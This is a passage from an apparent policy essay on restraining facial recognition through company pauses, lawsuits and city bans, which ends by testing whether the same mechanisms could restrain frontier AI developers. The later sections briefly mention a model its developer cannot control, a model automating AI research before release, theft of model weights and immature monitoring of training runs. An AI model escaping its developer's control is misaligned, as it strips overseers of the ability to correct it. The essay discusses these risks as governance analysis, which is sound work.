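Eugene Green, the councilman who had introduced the repeal, still defended the technology, saying that solving one crime in ten years without abuse would be a victory. The police pointed out that they had not arrested anyone based on a match alone, which suggests that officers were looking for other evidence, as they should. The log does show that the tool could not have done much about the crime wave that had persuaded the council to bring it back. It doesn't show that facial recognition is useless to police in general, because the rules limited searches to violent crimes and missing people, and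 some of the pictures were too poor to use.

### The private cameras in New Orleans

The log also did not cover a much larger system. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde, runs a network of about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches. Since 2022, about 200 of them have been able to search for faces in real time. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) describes a watchlist of roughly 250 people, some wanted by the authorities and others chosen by Lagarde. When a camera recognized someone on the list, the system could alert the police.

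The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May 2025. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an ACLU article, cites the Post's finding that the cameras had played a role in dozens of arrests. The official searches had led to one arrest in their first eleven months. City law allowed limited searches in investigations but prohibited using the technology as a "surveillance tool". Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had paused the live alerts in April 2025 because she thought they might be illegal.

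The pause seems to have been partial at best. Lagarde told NPR that he still sent the police "unsolicited" tips, and he kept supplying matches to state police and federal agencies (Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025)). Stanley describes emails in which officers were still sending photos of suspects to Project NOLA in November 2025. The police department dismissed a complaint about this on the grounds that sending a photo was not a "use" of facial recognition, a definition that would also cover the Austin officers' requests to Leander.

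Kirkpatrick wanted the city to build its own live system, partly because police can't protect people's privacy through a private business they don't control. She had some evidence that the technology helped, since her officers had used facial recognition to identify one of ten men who escaped from the city's jail in May 2025. Lagarde argued that his network was more accountable than a public one because anyone hosting a camera could unplug it. People walking past the cameras have no such control. Law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that the arrangement looked like a "shell game" for avoiding the warrant police would need to follow someone continuously.

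Tom Bowman, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that neither Project NOLA nor the police had published any logs of matches and mistakes (Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*). A proposed ordinance would have authorized such arrangements and required reports on them, but its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025, leaving Project NOLA's private system without settled rules. The plan for a city system also stalled, partly because of fears that federal or state authorities would take it over for immigration enforcement.

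### Did bans make crimes harder to solve?

Police commonly argue that a ban keeps them from solving some cases. The usual measure is the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve. In the information systems conference paper *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, Kim and Joo (2025) found a statistically significant drop in clearance rates after full bans. The drop was about the same across races and genders, which they took as a challenge to the assumption that the technology is biased.

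Few other researchers have looked at the bans. *Facing Facts* (Latkowski, 2024), a Georgetown thesis, examines their effect on policing. Taliaferro studied crime rates instead of clearance, using 293 Massachusetts municipalities from 2017 to 2023. He compared how crime rates changed in the eight that passed bans and in the others over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. If crime fell everywhere, the comparison removes the shared fall and leaves whatever was different about the cities with bans.

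He found no clear effect on most crimes. The exception was property damage, which rose by about four incidents a month per 100,000 people, but even this result is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 9.2, so it includes no change at all, and the result passes only a looser test that gives a false alarm one time in ten. Taliaferro ran that test on twelve measures of crime:

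12 × 0.1 = 1.2

He should therefore expect about one false positive even if the bans had no effect. Four of his eight cities had no reported searches for a ban to stop, which would hide an effect in the other four. A second analysis, of cities across the country, dates Springfield's ban a year earlier than the first.

The best-known evidence in favor of the technology comes from cities that adopted it. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and uses differences in when they adopted facial recognition. Homicide and other serious violence fell after adoption, by more in the cities that adopted early, and racial disparities in arrests for violence did not grow. But police departments choose when to buy technology, and one that buys face search early may also be better funded, or may be buying cameras and hiring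 analysts at the same time. The study period also ends just as most of the bans began, and even if adoption reduced violence, banning the technology after three years of use would not necessarily increase it.

An earlier study suggests the opposite about race. Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that police use of facial recognition was associated with more arrests of Black people and fewer of white people. Thaddeus Johnson told Ng that he didn't have enough data to show that the technology had caused the difference. Because the study compared cities within a single year, it also can't show whether the difference in arrests came before or after police began using the technology.

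Kim and Joo's result is hard to reconcile with the New Orleans log. Suppose a city has 5,000 violent crimes a year and its police run 15 face searches, as New Orleans did. If every search solved a case that would otherwise have stayed unsolved, a ban would lower the clearance rate by

15 ÷ 5,000 = 0.3 percentage points

The actual result in New Orleans was one arrest, which makes the figure 0.02 points. Clearance rates vary by far more than that from year to year.

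A ban might matter more to a police force that uses facial recognition more heavily. New York's police made 9,850 requests in 2019 and got 2,510 possible matches, but New York has no ban on police use. The official numbers may also be much too low. The cases of Boston's detectives and Project NOLA show that police may use facial recognition without their city knowing. A ban that stopped all hidden use could hinder police more than one would estimate from the logs, but bans are least likely to stop that kind of use.

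Timing is a better explanation. Most of the bans date from 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic, the protests over George Floyd's killing and a rise in homicide all affected policing. *More Policing, Less Murder* (2025), from the police advocacy group LELDF, describes officers making fewer stops and arrests, experienced staff leaving and clearance rates falling to historic lows. The group blames hostility to the police, which is disputable, but the staff shortage in New Orleans was real. Comparing cities with and without bans corrects for this slump only if it hit both groups equally. There is reason to expect it was worse in the cities with bans, because cities where people were most upset with the police were the most likely to pass one. Austin, for example, banned facial recognition in the same resolution that restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants.

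The drop was also even, which fits a general decline in police work, since that would affect everybody's cases. If losing the tool had caused the drop, it should probably have been concentrated in the cases where police used the tool most, and in New Orleans almost every search was for a Black suspect. Only about two dozen places have bans, so a few cities with unusually bad years could also produce much of the result. A more convincing test would separate cities whose police had been running searches from cities whose police had not.

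### Wrongful arrests

Supporters of bans most often cite one harm, the arrest of an innocent person after a false match. MacMillan counted seven such arrests in the United States by May 2024, six of them of Black people, based on lawsuits the victims had filed. By January 2025 a Post investigation had confirmed eight, seven of them of Black people (Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025)). The most recent count, from the Federation of American Scientists in March 2026, is at least nine.

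The true number is probably higher. Police rarely mention a face search in their reports, and in most places prosecutors don't have to tell the defendant about it. Someone who accepts a plea deal may never find out that police used a face search to identify them.

Even so, it is hard to show that the bans prevented any wrongful arrests. If the places with bans hold about 3% of the country's population and would otherwise have had a proportional share of the nine known cases, the bans prevented about a quarter of one arrest. The bans still have a point, since their supporters also want to stop police from tracking people who have done nothing wrong. But their benefit is as hard to detect in the data as their drawbacks.

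A city's ban also can't protect its residents from searches by police elsewhere. In 2022 the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, used facial recognition to identify a man suspected of stealing luxury purses. The match was wrong, and the man it named, who lived outside the parish, spent a week in jail in Georgia.

Detroit reduced its facial recognition searches without a ban. Its police are known to have misidentified three people. All three cases led to lawsuits, and one plaintiff won $300,000 and a commitment to reform. After the police tightened their rules, they used the technology nine times in 2025, down 91% from 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. Other changes in those two years may have contributed to the drop. Detroit's 2025 total is about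 the same as the number of searches a year that Austin's police are known to have obtained under a ban.

Opponents of bans can reasonably cite Detroit as an example of the alternative they want. ITIF (2020), the industry-backed think tank, argued that better standards, accountability and transparency would make bans unnecessary, and that more productive police forces could employ fewer officers. This argument assumes that the benefits are worth having, but RAND's *Practical Approach to Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement* (2025) concluded that nobody had yet measured them and weighed them against the risks, which it called substantial. Detroit also tightened its rules only after the wrongful arrests and the lawsuits, so its example is less encouraging for a city that wants to avoid them.

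### New York's bills on private use

The most ambitious local proposal of 2026, a bill in New York's City Council, would bar stores, arenas, concert venues and other businesses open to the public from using biometric recognition to identify or verify customers. It would also stop them from selling or sharing the data. The bill's best-known target is Madison Square Garden, whose owner has used facial recognition to keep out lawyers from firms that were suing the company, including a mother who was accompanying a Girl Scout troop to a show.

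The bill combines Portland's approach with the one in Illinois. Customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation, the same amount as under BIPA. But BIPA lets businesses scan customers who give written consent, and the bill would ban businesses in New York from scanning customers at all.

By August 14, 2026, the bill had 28 co-sponsors on the 51-member council and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). It still needed the backing of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, who had not endorsed it. A companion bill with further limits on selling and sharing the data did not have a majority. Both bills target private businesses, so the city's police could keep running facial recognition searches.

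## Did the stopgaps bring a general law closer?

Amazon and Microsoft both said they were waiting for Congress when they announced their 2020 pauses. IBM called in its letter for "a national dialogue" about police use. *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), a statement from the Washington think tank New America, cited all three companies in urging lawmakers to act.

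A temporary measure such as a pause, lawsuit or city ban could be a bridge to a general law, lasting until the law passes and making it more likely. It could also be a substitute, reducing the pressure for a law so that it passes later or never. Or it could have no effect on legislators, even if a pause and a bill appear in the same month.

### Promises without penalties

A stopgap has to work until a law replaces it, and the chemical industry offers evidence on whether companies keep their promises when nobody enforces them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, a program that the main US chemical trade association created in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after several accidents, above all the one at Bhopal in India that killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they chose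 their own pollution targets and graded their own progress. The association could expel a member but had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox used federal emissions reports from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how little of it a company could spill before having to report the accident:

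weight = 1 ÷ reporting limit in pounds

A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol because those were the limits for the two chemicals. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

The firms that joined were dirtier than others in the same lines of business. After 1990 they also improved more slowly than non-members. That second result disappeared in a stricter analysis that compared each firm with itself over time, but few firms joined or left during those years, which limited what it could detect. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. The industry's total emissions, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise great progress even though the program may have contributed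 nothing to it.

King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry, whose own safety institute was backed by a federal regulator. The institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", which the facial recognition pauses lacked. But a promise not to sell something is simpler to keep than a promise to pollute less, and Amazon and Microsoft have kept their pauses in force, though they interpret them narrowly. Responsible Care is a better guide to what companies do with vague commitments, such as IBM's refusal to condone mass surveillance.

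### Can a modest promise forestall a law?

A pause can last for years and still take the place of a general law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect on officials matters most here because they are closer to writing the rules than voters are.

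In the experiments, the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, but NEC, Idemia and Clearview kept selling facial recognition to police in 2020. The companies that paused also asked for a law, whereas companies that adopt voluntary programs usually hope to show that no law is necessary. Both differences suggest that the effect was weaker than in the experiments. However, voters who had heard of Amazon but not Idemia might well have thought that the whole industry had stopped selling to police.

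Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, reach a similar result with a mathematical model of a firm, activists and a regulator. In the model, when the regulator is active, the firm restrains itself to preempt public rules, while activists start and continue boycotts to make such rules more likely. The published version adds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. If the model is right, the ACLU may have given up some of its leverage for a law when its campaign against Amazon won a pause.

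Other experiments have found that support for legislation can also rise when a company says that police should not yet have a technology it profits from, though the effect depends on people's politics. People may conclude from such an announcement that the technology needs regulating.

### Six years of bills in Congress

On June 26, 2020, fifteen days after Microsoft's announcement, four House members and two senators announced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. *Reps. Pressley, Jayapal, Tlaib, Clarke & Sens. Markey, Merkley Announce Legislation* (Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley, 2020) described the bill as following the companies' pledges. The bill would have barred federal agencies from using facial recognition, or software that recognizes people by their voice or gait, until Congress passed another act allowing it. State and local governments would have had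 to pass similar moratoriums to keep certain federal grants.

The bill borrowed from the local and state measures as well. It would have let people sue over the misuse of their biometric data, as BIPA does, and barred courts from admitting evidence that an agency obtained in violation of the bill. States and cities could still have made their own rules. Even this bill was narrower than a general law, because it did not restrict private companies' use of the technology.

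The pledges gave the bill's supporters an argument. New America's Lauren Sarkesian said the companies' acknowledgment of the civil rights problem "should serve as a wake-up call to policymakers". But the sponsors had other reasons. Axios' *Bill would ban police use of face recognition* (2020) noted that the bill was announced after the news that a false match had led to the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area. One of the sponsors, Senator Jeff Merkley, evidently did not need the pauses to persuade him. Biometric Update's *Proposed U.S. Senate bill to halt facial biometrics use by law enforcement* reported that he had proposed a moratorium on police use that February, before the pauses, with an exception for searches under a warrant.

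The 2020 bill failed to advance, according to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*. Its sponsors tried again on June 15, 2021 (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal and Lawmakers Introduce Bicameral Legislation*, 2021). A third attempt followed on March 7, 2023 (U.S. Congress, *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023*, 2023). Jayapal's office announced a fourth on September 25, 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service reprinted.

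| Bill | Introduced or announced | What it would do | Backers named at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act | February 2020 | Halt police use without a warrant until a commission reports | Two Democratic senators |
| Moratorium Act | 2020, 2021, 2023, 2026 | Ban federal use and tie grants to matching state and local bans | Democrats and one independent |
| Traveler Privacy Protection Act | May 2025 | Limit use in airports | Three Republican and three Democratic senators |
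| Facial Recognition Act | July 2025 | Regulate police use | Six House Democrats |
| ICE Out of Our Faces Act | February 2026 | Ban use by ICE and Customs and Border Protection, and delete their data | Four Democrats |

Support for the moratorium hardly grew. Two senators announced the 2020 version and five backed the next one. *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, lists the same five, and IANS lists four in 2026. Others may have signed on later, but no Republican appears in any of these announcements. The Security Industry Association opposed the bill, according to Security Sales' *Federal Ban on Facial Recognition Reintroduced; SIA Opposes, Speaks Out*.

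Bills milder than an outright ban also stalled in Congress. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025), a page on a legislation-tracking service, lists no action after the bill went to committee. LegiScan's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025) shows the same for the airport bill, even though it had support from both parties.

IANS reports that by 2026 the sponsors were also making a different argument for the bill, pointing to the phone app that immigration agents use to scan faces. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, adds two lawsuits that the ACLU filed that year over wrongful arrests in Maryland and Florida. The company pauses, if they ever helped the bill, were probably no longer helping it much.

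### The states that passed laws

Several states passed laws on facial recognition, mostly covering police and other public agencies. Washington's governor signed one in March 2020 that lets agencies use the technology if they publish reports on it and have people review important decisions. Police generally need a warrant for continuous surveillance. The pauses can't have caused this law, because it came more than two months before them. Microsoft supported the bill, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked there. The company was therefore asking for rules that would permit police use before it announced that it would wait for such rules.

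Massachusetts offers the best evidence that city bans helped bring about a broader law. The state's ACLU campaigned for city bans and a state law at the same time, and most of the eight city bans came before the legislature acted in December 2020. Lawmakers first passed a near-total ban on government use. Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign it, and they settled for a rule that police must normally get a judge's permission and have the state police, the FBI or the motor vehicle registry run the search. Police in four of the cities with bans had used state searches of ID photos, so the state law regulated a practice that the city bans had not ended everywhere. But the bill was a response to George Floyd's killing, and it might have covered facial recognition even without the city bans.

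Maine followed in 2021 with a stricter law that bars most government use but allows searches in serious criminal cases. Voters in Portland, its largest city, had strengthened a local ban the previous November. This is again the order one would expect if stopgaps lead to general laws, but one city's vote is weak evidence of why the legislature acted.

Virginia's 2021 ban stopped local police from using the technology unless the legislature expressly authorized it, so it was designed to last until lawmakers wrote rules. They did so within a year. The new law allows police to run searches for listed purposes, requires software that scores at least 98% accuracy in a federal test, and prohibits officers from treating a match as probable cause for an arrest. In a strict sense the ban succeeded as a stopgap, because it led to a law. But that law allowed much of what the ban had stopped, and people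 who had supported the ban as a first step toward something permanent may have felt cheated.

In California, neither city bans nor a temporary state ban led to a lasting state law. In 2019 the state banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years. San Francisco and Oakland already had broader bans, and Alameda soon adopted one. The state ban expired at the start of 2023, after an attempt to extend it failed. If city bans reliably led to state laws, California should have been one of the first states to get one.

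Maryland's 2024 law limits police facial recognition searches to serious crimes and requires prosecutors to disclose the searches to defendants. Its more obvious cause was the 2022 arrest of Alonzo Sawyer, after software wrongly matched him to a man who had assaulted a bus driver. None of these laws visibly depended on the vendors' pauses.

Campaigners still cite city bans when they argue for new laws. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* lists Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis as places that have passed bans, and argues that New York should be next. The coalition supports four state bills, which cover police, landlords, schools and businesses open to the public. Those bills were still pending in 2026.

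### Using a law that already exists

The Federal Trade Commission issued its Rite Aid order of December 2023 under its general power to stop unfair business practices, which is much older than facial recognition, so it didn't need a new statute. According to the commission's complaint, the pharmacy chain used the technology in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, accused them in front of others and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Besides the five-year ban on using the technology, the commission made Rite Aid delete the images it had collected and the software it had developed from them.

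The order had little effect on Rite Aid's stores, since the company had dropped facial recognition in 2020 and closed its last shops in 2025. It was mainly useful as a warning to other retailers, who could read in the complaint what the commission considered unfair. It could also encourage the view that existing law is enough, even though Rite Aid had used the system for eight years and the order came three years after it stopped.

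### Europe's law and Britain's delay

The European Union passed a comprehensive law, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, a practice that closely matches Clearview's method. It also generally forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in serious crimes. Police may use it in these cases only if their country's law allows it, and they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority.

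These exceptions allow less than most American police rules do, but they still allow considerable police use. The ban also covers only live searches, so a detective who runs a saved photograph through a database, as American detectives usually do, faces lighter rules under the Act. A city like San Francisco, which bans both, is therefore stricter than the EU in some respects.

Europe's timetable is also a useful measure of how long a stopgap has to last. Even though the EU was actively trying to legislate, nearly four years passed between the Commission's proposal and the first prohibitions, compared with the one year Amazon originally set for its pause.

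British police expanded their use of live facial recognition without a dedicated law. In August 2020 Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, won an appeal against South Wales Police because its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policies and resumed using the technology. The government did not open a consultation on a specific legal framework until December 2025. Peters (2026) reports in *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout* that some English councils also match faces against a police database in real time, and that councils want more regulation as their own use increases.

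Britain's experience counts against the claim that stopgaps are why America has no federal law. Britain had no city bans or Illinois-style lawsuits to reduce pressure for a national law, yet police use grew for years before the government proposed rules. But Britain's general data protection and human rights law may have reduced that pressure instead.

### Bridge, substitute or neither

The argument that the pauses substituted for a law rests mostly on timing. Public anger at the police was at its height in June 2020, and the best-known companies withdrew from the dispute within a week. Amazon and Microsoft then had little reason to press Congress hard, because they had few police customers to win back. A pause motivates a company to lobby for a law only if the company loses significant business while it waits. When Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, it also gave up the deadline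 it could have used to urge lawmakers to act.

Defenders can answer that the pauses held, as a stopgap should, and weren't the reason Congress failed to act. Congress had already spent years debating a general privacy law without passing one. Without any restrictions, police would have run more facial recognition searches while Congress deliberated, and there might still have been no law.

The second argument seems stronger for Congress, where there is no good evidence that the pauses helped or hurt. At the state level, city bans probably helped in Massachusetts and perhaps in Maine. BIPA influenced the wording of later bills, including the federal moratorium bill and New York City's proposal, but Congress has not passed the first and the city council had not passed the second by August 2026.

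Researchers could get better evidence by repeating the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues with facial recognition. They could tell some legislators' staff that three large companies had stopped selling it to police, tell others that the whole industry had stopped, and tell the rest nothing. If the pauses brought a general law closer, support for one should be higher among staff who hear about them. Internal emails and meeting notes would show whether Amazon and Microsoft spent the years after 2020 asking for a law or arguing against one. Federal lobbying reports are easier to get but less useful, because they list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took.

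City bans would need a different test. Researchers would compare states where several cities had passed bans with similar states where none had, and count how many in each group passed a state law within a few years. Massachusetts would support the idea that city bans lead to state laws, and California would count against it. Researchers would also have to record what each law allowed, because otherwise they would mistakenly count Virginia as a success for people who wanted a ban.

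## The argument from facial recognition to frontier AI, premise by premise

Several writers have suggested that the restraints on facial recognition could work on other kinds of AI. In *Bring on the Technology Bans*, published a month after Oakland's ban, Toyama (2019) proposed legal bans and moratoriums on other emerging technologies, especially those using AI. He thought companies should have to get permission before releasing something whose effects nobody could predict. MultiState's *How Facial Recognition Regulation Previews AI Policy Battles* (2023) called the Illinois right to sue a "particularly powerful lever" for regulating AI.

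IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked Joy Buolamwini, the co-author of *Gender Shades*, whether she wanted to see a reversal on generative AI. She gave the example of Facebook deleting a billion face templates, and said that "when there is resistance and scrutiny, there can be change". Her concerns were autonomous weapons and people losing access to health care, housing and work. The comparison is harder to make for risks specific to frontier AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its developer can't control.

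At its strongest, the argument has seven premises and a conclusion. The first six are meant to be true of both technologies:

1. A few companies supply the technology, so pressure on a few firms is enough.
2. The thing to restrain is a use in a particular place.
3. The harm falls on identifiable people, so somebody can sue.
4. The buyers answer to local voters.
5. Campaigners, courts and councils have time to act.
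6. Governments want restraint, or at least don't punish it.
7. Under these conditions, pauses, lawsuits and local bans restrained some uses of facial recognition without a general law.
8. Therefore the same mechanisms could partly restrain frontier AI developers before a comprehensive law exists.

The conclusion is fairly modest, and no mechanism depends on all six similarities. A company can pause regardless of who its customers are, and a lawsuit needs only one defendant. If one similarity does not hold, that may weaken one mechanism without much affecting the other two.

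### Few suppliers

This premise matters most to voluntary pauses, and at first sight it seems truer of frontier AI than of facial recognition. In 2018 NIST tested face search algorithms from 45 developers. By February 2023 it had tested algorithms from more than 100, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. With so many suppliers, three companies could leave the market with little effect on police.

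Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, largely because of the cost. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) estimates that training a large generative model takes roughly 100 times as much computing as earlier systems did, which leaves other businesses dependent on a few providers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, which are specialized AI chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI.

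Face search also started with a few capable companies. Google and Facebook each built a tool that could name a stranger from a photograph, and each held it back. In 2011 Google's Eric Schmidt said it was the only technology the company had built and then decided was too dangerous to release, according to Fast Company Middle East. About six years later, in 2017, a small start-up called Clearview was willing to launch an app that did what the two much larger companies had declined to offer. The journalist Kashmir Hill told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that Clearview had made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one".

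In frontier AI, the companies most likely to play Clearview's part are those that release open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and run it without the developer's help. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how closely these models follow the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each open model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

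Other measures give a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found gaps of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can more easily tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. A pause in unreleased work could therefore hold back more than the public scores suggest.

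Even so, all these gaps are under a year. If every leading closed developer had stopped on December 3 and Moonshot had kept up its recent pace, it would have matched their best public model in about three months. It might have taken longer if Moonshot had been learning from its rivals' products.

The number of possible suppliers also grows as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Take a model that needs 100,000 GPUs today. After two years, the same capability would need

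100,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 11,000 GPUs at the slow rate

100,000 ÷ 60² ≈ 28 GPUs at the fast rate

The range is hard to plan around because only large companies could train such a model at the slow rate, while a small business could at the fast rate.

The best reply is that an open model still needs a developer that can afford to train it. Even with Moonshot, Amazon and a few others added, the list has far fewer firms than the hundred that make facial recognition software. But American campaigners have little hold over Moonshot, which also has a commercial reason to give its weights away. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own machines.

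Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. A business that has downloaded Kimi could keep using it even if Moonshot closed, whereas a police force that lost Rekognition had to find another vendor. Pressure on a few firms can probably delay the most advanced capabilities by some months, but it is unlikely to delay them for the six years that Google and Facebook kept face search off the market.

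### A use in a place

Local bans and a company's decision to switch off a feature in Illinois both depend on this premise. Such rules suit face searches because a camera is on a particular street and a detective works for a particular city. Daniel Therrien, then Canada's privacy commissioner, told legislators that a ban made more sense for specific uses of facial recognition than for the technology itself, according to openparliament.ca (2019).

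Wang and Barocas argue that many existing rules assume AI of this kind, which they call predictive. Engineers build a predictive system for one task, often with the customer, so both can foresee most of what might go wrong. A generative model may write children's stories for one user and legal documents or software for the next. These uses mainly share technical features, such as the size of the model, so rules meant to cover all of them tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

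Wang and Barocas conclude that lawmakers should mostly regulate what people do with AI. This supports the comparison with facial recognition, because a rule on using a language model to screen job applicants could look much like a rule on using face matching in shops. But they make an exception, with catastrophic risks in mind, for cases that meet three conditions: rules about uses are impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of regulating the technology itself outweigh the harm.

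Barnett's paper helps explain why rules about uses might miss those risks. A model that can automate AI research might help its developer build a far more dangerous one, and this could happen inside the company before it sold anything. Someone could also steal the model. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A city ordinance on what the police may buy would not address either risk.

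The best reply is that training also happens in a physical place. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, which are much easier to find than an officer emailing a photograph to the next town. A county that controls the land under a data center may have more influence over a training run than San Francisco had over the FBI.

That influence is crude, though. A county can refuse permission for a building, but once the building is running, local officials can't readily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Barnett says monitoring methods for telling these apart still need to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations. A developer that meets resistance in one county can also look for another.

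### Somebody who can sue

A face template describes one person, and in Illinois that person can sue without showing any further harm. The risk that a future model will help someone start an epidemic is shared by everyone. Until such an epidemic happens, no one can show that the risk has injured them in particular, and a federal court would probably dismiss a lawsuit over it for lack of a concrete injury.

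A disaster would leave plenty of victims, but they might struggle to hold the developer responsible. Wang and Barocas note that the law usually limits liability to harm that a defendant could have foreseen. Telephone makers, for example, aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. A company selling face search to the police knows what the police will do with it, but the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know what its customers will do, and another firm may have modified the model before it caused harm.

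The telephone comparison slightly understates frontier AI developers' responsibility. Several publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they look for and the safeguards those capabilities would require. A company that has tested whether its model can help with biological weapons can hardly argue that it never imagined such a use. Wang and Barocas also think that providers should keep some responsibility for downstream harm, because they can still control the systems they release.

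Writers and artists have now also sued AI developers over the use of their work in training, and other people have sued over false statements about them that AI systems generated. MultiState compared Clearview's collection of photographs from social media with AI companies' collection of text from the internet. Lawsuits like these can be expensive for developers, but they mainly restrain the practice at issue, so a developer that paid for every book it used could still train a dangerous model.

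A better reply is that legislatures can create a right to sue where none existed, as Illinois did in 2008. A state could fix a sum that a developer owes if it releases a model without the tests it promised. Legislators would then have to decide whom the developer owes. Under BIPA, that was obviously the person whose face or finger the company scanned, but a skipped safety test wrongs no one in particular. Clearview could not have paid BIPA's fixed damages, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

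### Buyers who answer to voters

San Francisco's supervisors could ban face searches by the police because the police work for the city. Most buyers of AI are private businesses and individuals spread over many countries.

*The Kimi K3 Moment* (Bochinski, 2026) describes a typical purchase. Bochinski, a software developer, ran Kimi K3 alongside Anthropic's model, Claude, on his normal coding work and couldn't tell their results apart. Kimi cost $3 per million tokens of input, and Claude's top model cost $10. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) This is one programmer's opinion, but it shows a buyer choosing on quality and price, without any city council having a say.

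Some AI buyers do answer to voters. Schools, police forces and city offices all use AI, and local politicians can forbid it there as they forbade facial recognition searches. Such bans might well protect residents from bad automated decisions, but they would have little effect on a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

A city could also restrict private businesses' use of an AI product, as Portland did with facial recognition. But a developer that withdrew the product from one city could still sell it elsewhere and train the next model.

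This premise's weakness is a problem for local bans but hardly matters to the other two mechanisms. BIPA lawsuits, for instance, target companies, which were never accountable to voters.

### Time to act

Illinois passed BIPA in 2008, and Facebook shut down its photo tagging system in 2021. Raschka's figures imply that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became publicly available on June 9, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, which is 84 days later. In thirteen years there would be room for about 56 such intervals:

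13 × 365 ÷ 84 ≈ 56

This exaggerates the contrast because BIPA lay almost unused for its first several years. Shorter episodes make a fairer comparison:

| From | To | Time | 84-day intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA passes | Facebook's shutdown | 13 years | 56 |
| Users sue Facebook | Facebook's shutdown | 6 years | 26 |
| Proposal of the EU's AI Act | Its first prohibitions | Nearly 4 years | 16 |
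| ACLU campaign against Amazon | Amazon's pause | 2 years | 9 |

Delay weakens lawsuits more than it weakens bans or voluntary pauses. If a court took six years to decide a complaint about Fable 5, the product might have been out of use for five years by the time of the ruling. Voluntary pauses can be very quick, since IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced theirs within a week. San Francisco's ban also took effect quickly, but only because the police were not running face searches.

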